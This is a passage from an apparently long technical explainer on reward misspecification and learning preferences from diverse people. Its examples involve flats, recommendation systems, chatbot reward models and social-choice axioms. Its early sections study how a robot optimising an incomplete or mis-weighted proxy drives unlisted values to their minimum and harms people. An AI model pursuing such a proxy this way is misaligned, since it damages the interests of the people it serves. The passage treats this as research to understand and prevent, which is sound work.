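| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy score rises throughout, while true utility peaks at 20 and then falls below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same gain followed by loss for every pair of features they put in the proxy.

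The loss in this example stops at a modest level because pushing a feature below zero increases its square and so frees no resources. Their main theorem is about unlimited losses. It concerns the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u. This set is compact for every u if and only if optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy that rises with its listed features eventually brings utility down to any chosen level, provided a missing feature can fall low enough. Compactness here roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u.

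Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a two-feature example. Utility is happiness x plus beauty y, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has both at 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A robot that maximises happiness alone pushes beauty to its minimum. If the minimum is 0, happiness reaches 4.25 and so does the total. If the minimum is −10, happiness reaches only 4.32 and the total is −5.68. Happiness can't exceed about 4.32, so reducing beauty further adds almost no happiness, and a lower minimum means a bigger loss.

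Some proxies would be harmless if the exchange rate never worsened. Neth gives an example in which utility is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, and the robot maximises only y. Each unit of x the robot gives up yields one unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so maximising y also maximises utility.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the designer gives the robot the proxy, so the robot does not infer it from behaviour. The theorem would also apply to an inferred reward function that rises with every listed feature. It does not apply to the service that learned a commute weight of −0.68 for Ana, because that service would seek out long commutes. An inferred weight can also carry some information about a missing feature, as Ana's commute weight did. But the correlation that makes this information useful may well fail when a system searches for extreme options.

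### Two remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that either of two changes can prevent the loss. One is to make the robot leave the missing features exactly as they are. If the proxy agrees with true utility when those features keep their current values, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. In the recommendation example, this would protect diversity and well-being, but it would achieve nothing from the starting point in the table because those two features already use nearly all of the resource.

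The other remedy is for the person to update the proxy as the world changes. A feature's sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. The person lists the J most sensitive features, lets the robot work for a short time, and then chooses again. In the example, a feature with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so sensitivity starts at 1/2 for revenue and engagement and at 1/14 for the other two. The designers' original list is therefore right at first. Once all four features reach a value of 5, no trade is worth making and the designers should stop the robot.

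This guarantee holds only if the robot never lowers a missing feature without using the resource that this frees, and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. If a robot could destroy well-being for almost no gain in revenue, the only safe instruction would be to switch it off immediately.

Combining the remedies works better than using either alone. The robot trades only between the most and least sensitive features and keeps the others fixed, which converges on the best possible state. Neth objects that choosing those features requires measuring all of them and knowing how much each contributes to utility, and people usually use a proxy because they can't do this. He suggests a weaker rule for people who can tell only whether things are getting better or worse. They should stop when things get worse and try to build a better proxy. This limits the damage but does not guarantee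 a good outcome.

### Testing the assumptions

The argument depends on listed and missing features competing for the same resource. Cheap flats near both the office and Ana's family may be scarce, so a service that requires a short commute could well reduce her time with them. A new railway line that shortened her commute without changing the flats on offer would not reduce that time.

The assumption that true utility rises with every feature matters less. It can fail, since Ana might like to live near her family but not next door. Neth points out that missing features still fall to their minimum values in such cases, because that result only requires the proxy to rise with the features it includes. Whether the fall hurts anyone is a separate question.

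The floors matter more. In Neth's example with a floor of 0, the robot lowers the total from 6 to 4.25 if happiness and beauty both start at 3, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if both start at 2. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so we can't tell from the condition alone whether a particular system will do harm. Ana's distance from her family also has a limit if she has to live in the town.

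Neth also finds the condition too strict in another way, because it excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value. When he compresses x + y to a scale from 0 to 1, keeping the order of all the states, the condition fails, but the robot still ends up in the same bad corner.

His alternative, Actual Balance, holds when some missing feature is now above its floor and every state with that feature at its floor would be worse than the present. A robot that fully optimises the proxy will then leave people worse off than they are now. The condition holds for Ana if she would rather keep her present flat than live as far as possible from her family, however short the commute. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, but one could check it by asking her, and she would only need to compare states, without putting numbers on them. Like the original theorem, it concerns where optimisation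 ends and doesn't show how soon the harm begins.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without dividing value into features, and with true rewards limited to between −1 and 1. It sets out conditions under which a sufficiently capable system that pursues almost any fixed objective about outcomes does much worse than one that acts at random. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

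### A complete list with the wrong weights

Completing the list would not remove every danger. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) adapt Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to an agent whose reward function rises with everything people care about but has the wrong tradeoff rates between those things. They call this a tradeoff proxy. An agent that optimises it strongly reaches the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no feature can rise without another falling.

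The point the system reaches on the frontier depends on how it makes trade-offs. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the set of possible states is bounded, some tradeoff proxy brings human value down to a given level or below if and only if the frontier contains a point where human value is that low. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant, and its objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some ways of trading these off, its best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

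The theorem shows that such proxies exist but, as Cross and colleagues stress, not that they are likely. Neth's example suggests how wrong the weights might have to be. With a floor of 0, the worst point on the frontier has a total of 4.25, which is exactly where the robot ended up when beauty was missing altogether. A robot maximising a weighted sum would end up there only if it gave happiness at least 19 times the weight of beauty. If it gave happiness twice the weight, it would reach a total of 6.47, only 0.17 below the best. Lowering the floor to −10 would not change that result, but it would reduce the total to −5.68 for the robot with the missing feature. In this example, then, listing a feature with a roughly right weight prevents nearly all of the loss.

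The shape of the frontier matters, however. Suppose people value 2a + b, the agent maximises a + 2b, and the constraint is a + b ≤ 5 with neither feature below 0. The agent chooses a = 0 and b = 5, which gives people a value of 5 when they could have had 10.

Cross and colleagues also drop the features and ask whether close agreement between the agent's reward function and human values would be enough. In a bounded, continuous world, it would not be. However small the permitted disagreement, some reward function stays within that limit but has its maximum, a narrow spike, at the state people value least. This fits the earlier robot experiments, in which learned rewards predicted preferences well but failed when optimised. Cross and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the function they construct is not one that training would naturally produce.

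*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same work, notes that each feature in the model could instead be one person's value function. A tradeoff proxy would then count everyone's interests in the right direction but could still sacrifice one person almost entirely for the others.

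## Fitting one set of weights to many people

Using a single score for everybody can favour some people at the expense of others, even when the feature list is complete. Suppose 70 per cent of a town's flat-hunters care only about the commute and value a shorter one at 1. The other 30 per cent use wheelchairs. They also value a shorter commute at 1, but they value step-free access at 5. Flat A has only the shorter commute, flat B has only step-free access, and the observer's list includes both features. The majority prefer A by 1 and the minority prefer B by 4, so B is better on average by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5.

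An observer who pools everyone's choices reaches the opposite conclusion. Under the logit model, people in the majority pick A with probability σ(1) = 0.731 and people in the minority with probability σ(−4) = 0.018, so A's share of all choices is

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517

The pooled model matches this share by scoring A higher than B, with a gap of ln(0.517 / 0.483) = 0.07. It barely reflects how strongly the minority prefers B, because they already pick B 98 per cent of the time. If they preferred B by 400 instead of 4, A would still get 51.2 per cent of the choices and the higher score.

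*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a similar case. A company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' judgements. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students lose advice they need to afford college. Hidden context is the paper's term for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model. Here it is the customer's income.

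### Pooled scores follow the Borda count

With two options, the pooled model gives a higher score to the one that people choose more often. For larger sets, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks options by their Borda count, which is how often people choose an option over each of the others, on average. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked lower on a ballot.

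The proof is short. Let û(a) be the fitted score of option a, and p(a, c) the share of people who choose a over c. Suppose the observer has unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and can give each option any score. At the maximum of the likelihood, every option a satisfies

sum over c ≠ a of σ(û(a) − û(c)) = sum over c ≠ a of p(a, c)

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number a actually gets. Adding σ(0) = ½ to both sides makes the left side a sum over all options, including a. That sum increases with û(a) and depends on a in no other way. So an option with more actual wins must have a higher score û.

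The Borda winner can lose to another option both on average utility and by majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with three options and people who always pick what they prefer:

| Option | Value to people | Average value | Share preferring it to each rival | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 60% of people, 0 to the rest | 6 | 60% over b, 60% over c | 0.60 |
| b | 3 to 90% of people, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 40% over a, 90% over c | 0.65 |
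| c | 2 to everyone | 2 | 40% over a, 10% over b | 0.25 |

Option b comes first because it beats c so often. If nobody had compared anything with c, a would have won. The people who like a could also make it win by all falsely claiming to prefer c to b, which would lower b's Borda count to 0.35 and put a first with 0.60. Anyone who knows how a reward model aggregates judgements therefore has a reason to misreport their own.

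The Borda count has some merit, though. When people choose without error, it equals an option's percentile rank on each person's own scale, averaged over people, so nobody gains influence by having a longer scale. Average utility adds up the raw numbers, which assumes that one unit means the same for everyone. That assumption is doubtful for inferred rewards, since people who choose erratically get smaller weights. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

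The ranking also depends on which options the observer happens to compare, which is harder to defend. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of people and three possible answers. The answers are worth 6, 1 and 4 to one type and 3, 9 and 4 to the other, so the second answer is best on average. The second answer has a higher Borda count than the first if the third makes up 2 per cent of the alternatives in the data, but a lower one if the third makes up 4 per cent. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more data in the same proportions would not correct the ranking.

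To see how common this is, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from their answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top answer for 136. These figures are only suggestive, because survey respondents pick the answers that describe them rather than the answers they think would be best for everyone.

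### Scoring the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose to give each option a distribution of scores instead of a single one, a method they call distributional preference learning. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each option and assumes that people choose a over b with probability

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version outputs a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores. Training maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices, as before. An option that people disagree about should get a wide distribution, however much data there is.

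They tested the method on comparisons that people had made for two purposes. Some judges had picked the more helpful of two chatbot answers and others the less harmful one, and the reward model was not told which. At first it could guess from the prompt, because most of the harmful requests were in the harmlessness half. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the opposite purpose. They then checked how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into misbehaving:

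| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, scored by its 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scored by its 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

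The method detected the mixture. In the version with a mean and deviation, the options explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when the two were combined. Learning distributions did not by itself make the reward model safer, since both versions did worse than the standard model when each answer was scored by its mean. Safety improved when each answer was scored by the bottom 1 per cent of its distribution, which penalises answers that some judges would strongly dislike.

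That sort of caution suits jailbreaks but would not help the wheelchair users. Compared with flat A, flat B is worth −1 to 70 per cent of people and 4 to the rest. A cautious system would judge B by the low end of that distribution, −1, and pick A again. A warning that people disagree about B is more useful to the wheelchair users, and Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that designers look at such options themselves. They do not establish when the estimated distributions are accurate.

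### Why more anonymous answers do not help

The observer in the town with wheelchair users can't correct the ranking by collecting more choices of the same kind. In another town, everyone might prefer A by 0.07. People there would also pick A 51.7 per cent of the time, yet A would be better on average. If answers are anonymous, the two towns produce identical data, so any method gives the same ranking for both and is wrong about one of them.

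Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking of options by average reward from anonymous comparisons when people choose without error. Shirali and colleagues extend this result to any choice model in which probabilities vary continuously with reward, including logit, as long as there are at least two options and two types of people.

Knowing which answers came from the same person helps the observer tell the two towns apart. Suppose the observer asks everyone about A and B twice, and people choose afresh each time. In the town with wheelchair users, 0.7 × 0.731² + 0.3 × 0.018² = 37.4 per cent of people pick A both times. In the town where everyone is alike, only 0.517² = 26.7 per cent do. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers like these to estimate how much reward differences vary between people, then use that estimate to correct the fitted model.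 In a simulation with three types of people, the uncorrected method favoured a compromise with a low average reward, while the corrected method favoured the options with the highest average reward.

They also consider asking one representative of every type about every pair. If all of them follow the logit model, the odds that they unanimously pick A rather than unanimously pick B are

exp(sum of their reward differences)

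so the unanimous cases alone reveal which option is better on average. For seven people from the majority and three wheelchair users, the sum is 7 − 12 = −5, and unanimity for B is about 148 times as likely as unanimity for A. But all ten would agree only about once in 10,000 tries. Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is hard to avoid. With more than three types, any loss function that trains a language model directly on such comparisons and reliably finds the best policy has to ignore every case of disagreement.

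When they tried this with three simulated types of people, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length, the reward model's agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent. The gain required extra labels, because they kept collecting new answers from the three types until all three agreed. They suggest that learning a separate reward function for each type and averaging the results may be more practical.

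### How often to ask the same person

Two answers per person can show that people differ, but may not be enough to rank the options. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) work out how many answers are enough to rank language models by average utility when preferences can vary without restriction between users and tasks. If the closest two models differ by Δ in average utility, each sampled user has to compare the same pair on the same task a number of times proportional to log(1/Δ). Fewer repeats cannot guarantee the right ranking, even with unlimited users. LM Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three per user across all tasks.

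The reason lies in how a preference relates to a choice probability. If someone picks A over B with probability p, her reward difference is ln(p / (1 − p)), which equals the infinite sum

(p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

Here p² is the probability that she picks A twice in a row, p³ that she picks it three times in a row, and so on. An observer who asks d times can estimate the first d terms without knowing p, and the rest shrink exponentially as d grows. In the town with wheelchair users, the first four terms, averaged over everyone, still put A ahead by 0.02. Adding the fifth puts B ahead by 0.003. The full sum would give the true gap of 0.5.

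A more obvious method is to estimate each person's reward difference by maximum likelihood, keep the estimate within known limits, and average. Aiyer and Shao show that this can require a number of repeats proportional to 1/Δ², because limiting the estimates biases the average. Another of their methods uses a random number of terms of the sum for each person and scales up the later terms to compensate. On average it needs a constant number of comparisons per person, between 1 and 2.24 in one set of simulations, though a few people have to answer many more.

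These results assume that each repeat is an independent draw from the logit model. Someone who remembers her last answer will probably repeat it, which would make her preference look much stronger than it is. The number of people needed still grows with 1/Δ², so detecting a small average difference requires many people.

### When the collective score must use the same features

The Borda result assumes that every option can have its own score. With a weighted sum over a fixed feature list, changing one option's score means changing a weight, which affects other options too. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies this case under the name linear social choice. Each option has a known feature vector, each voter ranks the options by her own weighted sum of those features, and the collective ranking must also come from a weighted sum of the same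 features.

Ge and colleagues ask whether the usual ways of fitting weights meet two conditions. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some possible ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, it must be the collective ranking. They prove that fitting weights with a logit model violates both conditions for some sets of voters and options. The same is true of minimising any other loss that is convex, never falls as disagreement with a voter grows, and is lower for some level of agreement than for a tie.

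Their construction uses three options and a near-copy of each. Here is a version with flats, in which the features are how lively the street is and how light the rooms are. Two-thirds of people have weights of 1 and 4, so they like lively streets and care a great deal about light. The other third have weights of −1 and 0 and want only quiet. Flats 2, 4 and 6 are slightly quieter versions of flats 1, 3 and 5, and flat 6 is also slightly lighter than flat 5:

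| Flat | Liveliness | Light | Reward to the majority | Reward to the minority | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |

Everyone prefers flat 6 to flat 5, the majority for its light and the minority for its quiet. But a logit model fitted to everyone's rankings of all 15 pairs gives weights of about 0.42 for liveliness and 0.09 for light, which put flat 5 above flat 6. The comparisons among flats that differ a lot determine these weights, because flats 5 and 6 are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order barely worsens the model's fit.

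If each flat could have its own score, this could not happen. Everyone prefers flat 6 to flat 5, so flat 6 must have the higher Borda count. The unanimous preference gets lost only because the observer pools people who disagree and also ties their scores to two features. (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that the original proof contains a wrong set of weights, but that correcting it saves the theorem.)

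Ge and colleagues show that a loss based on the majority preference for each pair of options achieves majority consistency, but that every rule using only majority preferences violates Pareto optimality in some case. Their own rule therefore also uses unanimous preferences. It first counts how many other options each one beats by majority vote, which is its Copeland score. It then fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the options that some set of weights could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. A linear program can check whether such weights exist.

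The rule satisfies both conditions. It also puts an option first if most voters rank it first, and never demotes a winner because a voter has moved it up. For the six flats, it returns the majority's ranking, with flat 6 above flat 5. But it ignores how strongly people feel, so it would choose flat A over the step-free flat, as the pooled model did.

Its guarantee also depends on the feature list. Some weights always respect every unanimous preference because each voter's own weights do, but this holds only if everyone's ranking comes from the listed features. If all the voters care about the same unlisted value, they may unanimously prefer an option that no weighted sum of the listed features could rank first.

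### Changing the algorithm, the features or the data

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that voters use the listed features. They start from the fact that a weighted sum cannot produce every ranking. If three options have values of 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, one weight can rank them upwards or downwards, but it cannot produce the other four of the six possible rankings. They therefore add a personal correction, called slack, to each option's score, and use a linear program to find the smallest total slack that satisfies every unanimous and majority preference by a small margin. If the majority preferences form a cycle, they first drop enough of them to break it.

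The corrections apply only to options that people have already ranked. For a new option the system has only the weights, and the weights that need the least slack may order many pairs wrongly when used alone. A further program therefore also penalises the weights for each comparison they get wrong. Nasipuri and colleagues tested it on rankings from a study in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 of these groups and described each statement by 768 features:

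| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear logit | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Linear program with penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

This is a large improvement, but the percentages measure fit to the same comparisons that the programs used to find the weights. With 768 weights for 2,000 statements, fitting those comparisons closely is easier than predicting new ones well, so the percentages don't show how well the weights would rank new statements.

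According to Nasipuri and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that fitting a polynomial reward of limited degree instead of a linear one still fails both conditions. They also found that a fitted linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality, and so respects unanimous preferences, if the feature differences between compared options point equally often in every direction, though it can still overrule majorities.

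The symmetry of such data explains both findings. If people choose without error, no direction gets special treatment and the fitted weights point along the average of everyone's weights, with each person's scaled to length 1. When everyone prefers flat 6 to flat 5, an average of their weights must prefer it too. For the two groups above, this average is

⅔ × (1, 4)/√17 + ⅓ × (−1, 0) = (−0.17, 0.65)

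It correctly ranks flat 6 above flat 5, but it also ranks flat 3 above flat 1, although two-thirds of people prefer flat 1. An observer who can choose which comparisons to request could aim for this balance, but one who only has existing records of real flats usually can't, because features such as size and rent are correlated.

### Disagreement that no score can order

Richer features can reveal conflicts that a shorter list hides. Suppose three equally large groups rank three flats, X, Y and Z, from best to worst. The first group ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two-thirds of people then prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, and no single score can agree with the majority on all three pairs.

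An observer whose feature list does not distinguish Y from Z would miss the cycle. X beats one of them and loses to the other, so it seems to win half the time, and equal scores for all three flats fit this perfectly. Those scores predict a person's choice correctly 50 per cent of the time. If the features distinguished all three flats, the observer could predict each pair separately and be right 67 per cent of the time. The best single ranking gets two majorities right and one wrong, so it is right (⅔ + ⅔ + ⅓)/3 = 56 per cent of the time.

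With the short list, the whole shortfall of 17 percentage points is representation error, which arises when features are too coarse to describe the options. With the richer list, the shortfall is 11 points, all from disagreement that no single score can order. Nasipuri and colleagues cite 2026 work by Dong and colleagues on this trade-off between representation and rationalisability (whether a single score can explain the choices). The richer list is still better in this example because its total error is lower. But adding more features would not reduce the error further, and the only way to predict these people better is to stop using one score for all of them.

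### Testing for shared preferences without a list

An observer can sometimes establish that two people have different values without using any features. Economists infer preferences from choices alone by treating each choice as evidence that the person ranks the chosen option above the rejected one. To test whether two people could share a utility function, the observer pools their choices and looks for a cycle, such as A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. If there is no cycle, some utility function agrees with all the pooled choices, but if there is one, adding features cannot produce such a function.

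Suppose flats P, Q and R have commutes of 30, 40 and 50 minutes. Ben picks P over Q and Q over R. Ana picks R over P because R is next door to her family. Each person's choices are consistent, and the two never judged the same pair, but together they put P above Q, Q above R and R above P. Ana and Ben therefore can't have the same utility function, and the observer can tell this without knowing about Ana's family.

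This simple test assumes that nobody chooses by mistake. Under a logit model, one person's choices can form a circle on their own. With enough repeated choices, the observer can use odds instead. The logarithm of the odds is again the reward difference, so if Ana and Ben share both their rewards and their level of randomness, then

ln odds(P over Q) + ln odds(Q over R) + ln odds(R over P) = 0

whichever of them supplies each term. If Ben's log odds are 1 for each of his two pairs, anyone who shares his rewards should have log odds of −2 for R over P, and so pick R only 12 per cent of the time. If Ana picks it far more often, she and Ben differ in their rewards or in how erratically they choose. If she picks R more than half the time, randomness alone can't explain it, because it could bring her choices closer to even but would not make her prefer the other flat.

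Finding no circle proves much less, because two people with opposite values can still pass the test if they have made only a few choices, or if none of the options they saw would have made them disagree. Ana and Ben would pass if they had only compared flats equally far from her family.

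## Giving each person or group its own weights

Suppose half the people in a town like central locations and give them a weight of +2, while the other half dislike them and give them −2. Between two flats that differ only in location, the first group picks the central one with probability σ(2) = 0.881 and the second with probability σ(−2) = 0.119. Together they pick it half the time, so a pooled model infers a weight of 0, as if nobody cared about location. A letting service that used this weight would have to choose between the flats at random, and would give each person the one they like less half the time.

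An observer who fits the two groups separately gets a weight of ln(0.881 / 0.119) = 2 for one and −2 for the other. Both analyses use the same single-feature list, so the people looked alike only because the observer had pooled them.

People don't usually come sorted into groups. As with the wheelchair users, though, their repeated choices can show that groups exist.

### Separate fits, classes and distributions

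The most direct method is to fit a separate logit model to each person's choices. It makes no assumptions about how people resemble one another, but it needs a lot of data from each person. For someone whose true weight is 2, the estimate has a standard error of about 1 after 10 choices and about 0.3 after 100. About 28 per cent of such people would pick the central flat all 10 times, which would make their maximum-likelihood estimates infinite. Every extra feature adds another weight to estimate for each person.

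A latent-class model needs less data from each person because it assumes that the population consists of a few groups, each with its own weights. The observer doesn't know who belongs to which group, so the usual fitting method alternates between two steps. The observer first uses Bayes' rule and a guess at each group's weights to calculate the probability that each person belongs to each group. The observer then refits each group's weights, counting everyone's choices in proportion to those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Once the groups are known, assigning a newcomer to one takes very little data. In the town above, a newcomer who made three central choices in a row would belong to the first group with probability σ(6) = 0.998.

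The drawback is that everyone still has to fit one of the groups. Someone with a true weight of 0.5 would typically pick the central flat about 12 times in 20, and the model would then be almost certain that her weight was 2.

The version for demonstrations is called multi-intention IRL. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) write in *Context Matters* that early methods clustered mixed demonstrations and learned a distinct reward function for each cluster. If someone removed the labels from the recordings in Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, such a method would try to separate the drives that avoid other cars from those that deliberately hit them by finding which reward function makes each drive most probable. A drive contains many decisions, so a single recording may be enough to assign a driver to a cluster, as long as the driver follows the same reward function throughout. Forsey-Smerek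 and colleagues object that separate reward functions prevent the clusters from sharing information. For example, if two groups of drivers both avoid collisions, the system would need enough recordings from each group to learn this separately.

Mixed logit lets the weights vary continuously. It assumes that each person's weights w are a draw from a distribution g, whose parameters θ might be a mean and a spread, and it averages the logit probabilities over that distribution:

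P(a) = ∫ P(a given w) · g(w; θ) dw

The integral usually has no exact solution, so the observer draws many sets of weights from g, averages the logit probabilities they produce, and adjusts θ until the averages fit the recorded choices. McFadden and Train (2000) point out in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* that a latent-class model is the special case in which g allows only finitely many sets of weights.

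Fitting θ describes the population. To estimate one person's weights, the observer applies Bayes' rule to that person's choices, with g as the prior. Someone with few recorded choices gets weights near the population average, and someone with many gets weights close to those from a fit to their choices alone. The estimates are poor if g has the wrong shape. In the divided town, a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the actual weights would put 38 per cent of people between −1 and 1, although nobody there has a weight in that range.

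Repeated choices by the same people are the best data for a mixed logit. One choice per person can be enough if the options vary, but the evidence is then indirect. If the central flat is also cheaper, by an amount that everyone values at 2, 74 per cent of people in the divided town would take it, against 88 per cent if nobody cared about location. But a pooled model can also produce 74 per cent, by roughly halving the weight on rent. The two explanations make different predictions only at other rents. With a discount worth 4, the divided town would take the central flat 94 per cent of the time, while the pooled model with the halved weight predicts 89 per cent. An observer who relies on differences this small needs a lot of data and the right form for g.

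Letting the weights vary between people also fixes the logit model's problem with similar options. If half the people strongly prefer bicycles to ponies and the other half strongly prefer ponies, a second bicycle takes almost all its riders from the first, and nearly half the people still choose the pony.

### What the McFadden–Train theorem promises

McFadden and Train prove that mixed logit can approximate essentially any random-utility model. In such a model, people choose the option with the highest utility, and part of that utility is random to the observer. The result holds if utility is a bounded, continuous function of the option's observed attributes, the person's observed characteristics and the random terms. The attributes and characteristics must also lie in closed, bounded sets, the number of options must have an upper limit, ties must have probability zero, and all the options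 must differ in their observed attributes. Under these conditions, for any tolerance η, there is a list of variables x and a distribution of weights on them for which the mixed logit's choice probabilities are within η of the true ones for every person and every set of options.

The theorem constructs its variables to meet a chosen tolerance, so it doesn't show that any feature list will do as long as the weights can vary. The variables can be any continuous functions of the observed attributes and characteristics, and there can be as many of them as necessary. The proof approximates the true utility by a polynomial, uses the polynomial's terms as the variables, and adds a Gumbel term too small to change many choices.

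A small example shows how much depends on this freedom. Suppose three flats have sizes 1, 2 and 3, and everybody always picks the middle one. If size is the only feature, a person with weight w picks the middle flat with probability

1 / (e^(−w) + 1 + e^w)

which is never more than one third. Averaging over people with different weights can't raise it above one third either, so no mixed logit with this list comes close to what people do. Adding the square of size solves the problem. With weights of 4c on size and −c on its square, the three flats score 3c, 4c and 3c, and a large c makes the middle one an almost certain choice. A new function of an attribute that the observer had already measured was enough.

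If the observer hasn't measured the attribute, no such function exists. An observer who records only commute can't distinguish two flats with equal commutes, so every distribution of commute weights predicts an even split between them. But Ana picks the one nearer her family 88 per cent of the time. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that options differ in their observed attributes. McFadden and Train allow identifiers such as brand names to count as attributes, so the observer could add each flat's address to the list. That would separate the two flats, but a weight on one address wouldn't help predict what Ana will think of a flat somewhere else.

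The theorem is also about choice probabilities, which can be right even when the weights are wrong, as Ana's weights were in all three towns. Values missing from the feature list distort the weights on the listed features, whether those weights are individual or pooled.

McFadden and Train acknowledge that their result doesn't show how many variables a good approximation needs or which distributions to try, and that more than one set of parameters may fit equally well. They cite simulation studies in which simple choices, such as a few latent classes, captured quite complex differences between people. They also provide a test for whether a mixed logit has left some variation in weights unmodelled. So once weights can vary, the logit form seldom limits the model, and the choice of variables matters more.

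### Learning the features from many people

Someone who uses a chatbot will rarely judge hundreds of pairs of answers, which is about what a separate reward model would need. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, spread the work over many people. The reward that person h assigns to answer y to prompt x is

r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y) · w_h

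where φ is a row of features that everyone shares and w_h holds that person's weights. Barreto and colleagues use a language model with its final layer replaced by one output per feature. In the first stage, they train the network and all the raters' weights together on comparisons labelled with an anonymous rater number. In the second stage, they freeze the features, collect a few comparisons from a new user and fit only her weights. This last step is an ordinary logit fit.

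They also work out how the required data depend on the number of people. Suppose m raters each judge n pairs, and losses lie between 0 and 1. For any fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ, its average loss on the training data differs from its true average loss by at most

(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(A/n + B))], with g = ln(2/δ)

Here A is the variance of the loss within one person's judgements, averaged over people, and B is the variance of the average loss between people. More judgements per rater reduce A/n but don't change B. If B is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the bound for 100 raters can't fall below about 0.042 however many pairs they judge, while for 10,000 raters it can fall to about 0.003. For a fixed total number of judgements, the bound is smallest when each comes from a different randomly drawn person. This helps the data represent the population, but a single judgement per person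 is far too little to fit anyone's own weights.

Other researchers arrived at the same architecture at about the same time, including Bose and colleagues with LoRe (low-rank reward modelling). LoRe takes the long row of numbers that an existing reward model computes for each answer and learns K directions in that space, each used as a feature. "Low-rank" means that K is small, so everybody's reward function is a mixture of a few shared ones. A person's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so with only one direction everyone would have the same reward function. The town divided over central locations would therefore need two directions, one for "central" and one for "not central".

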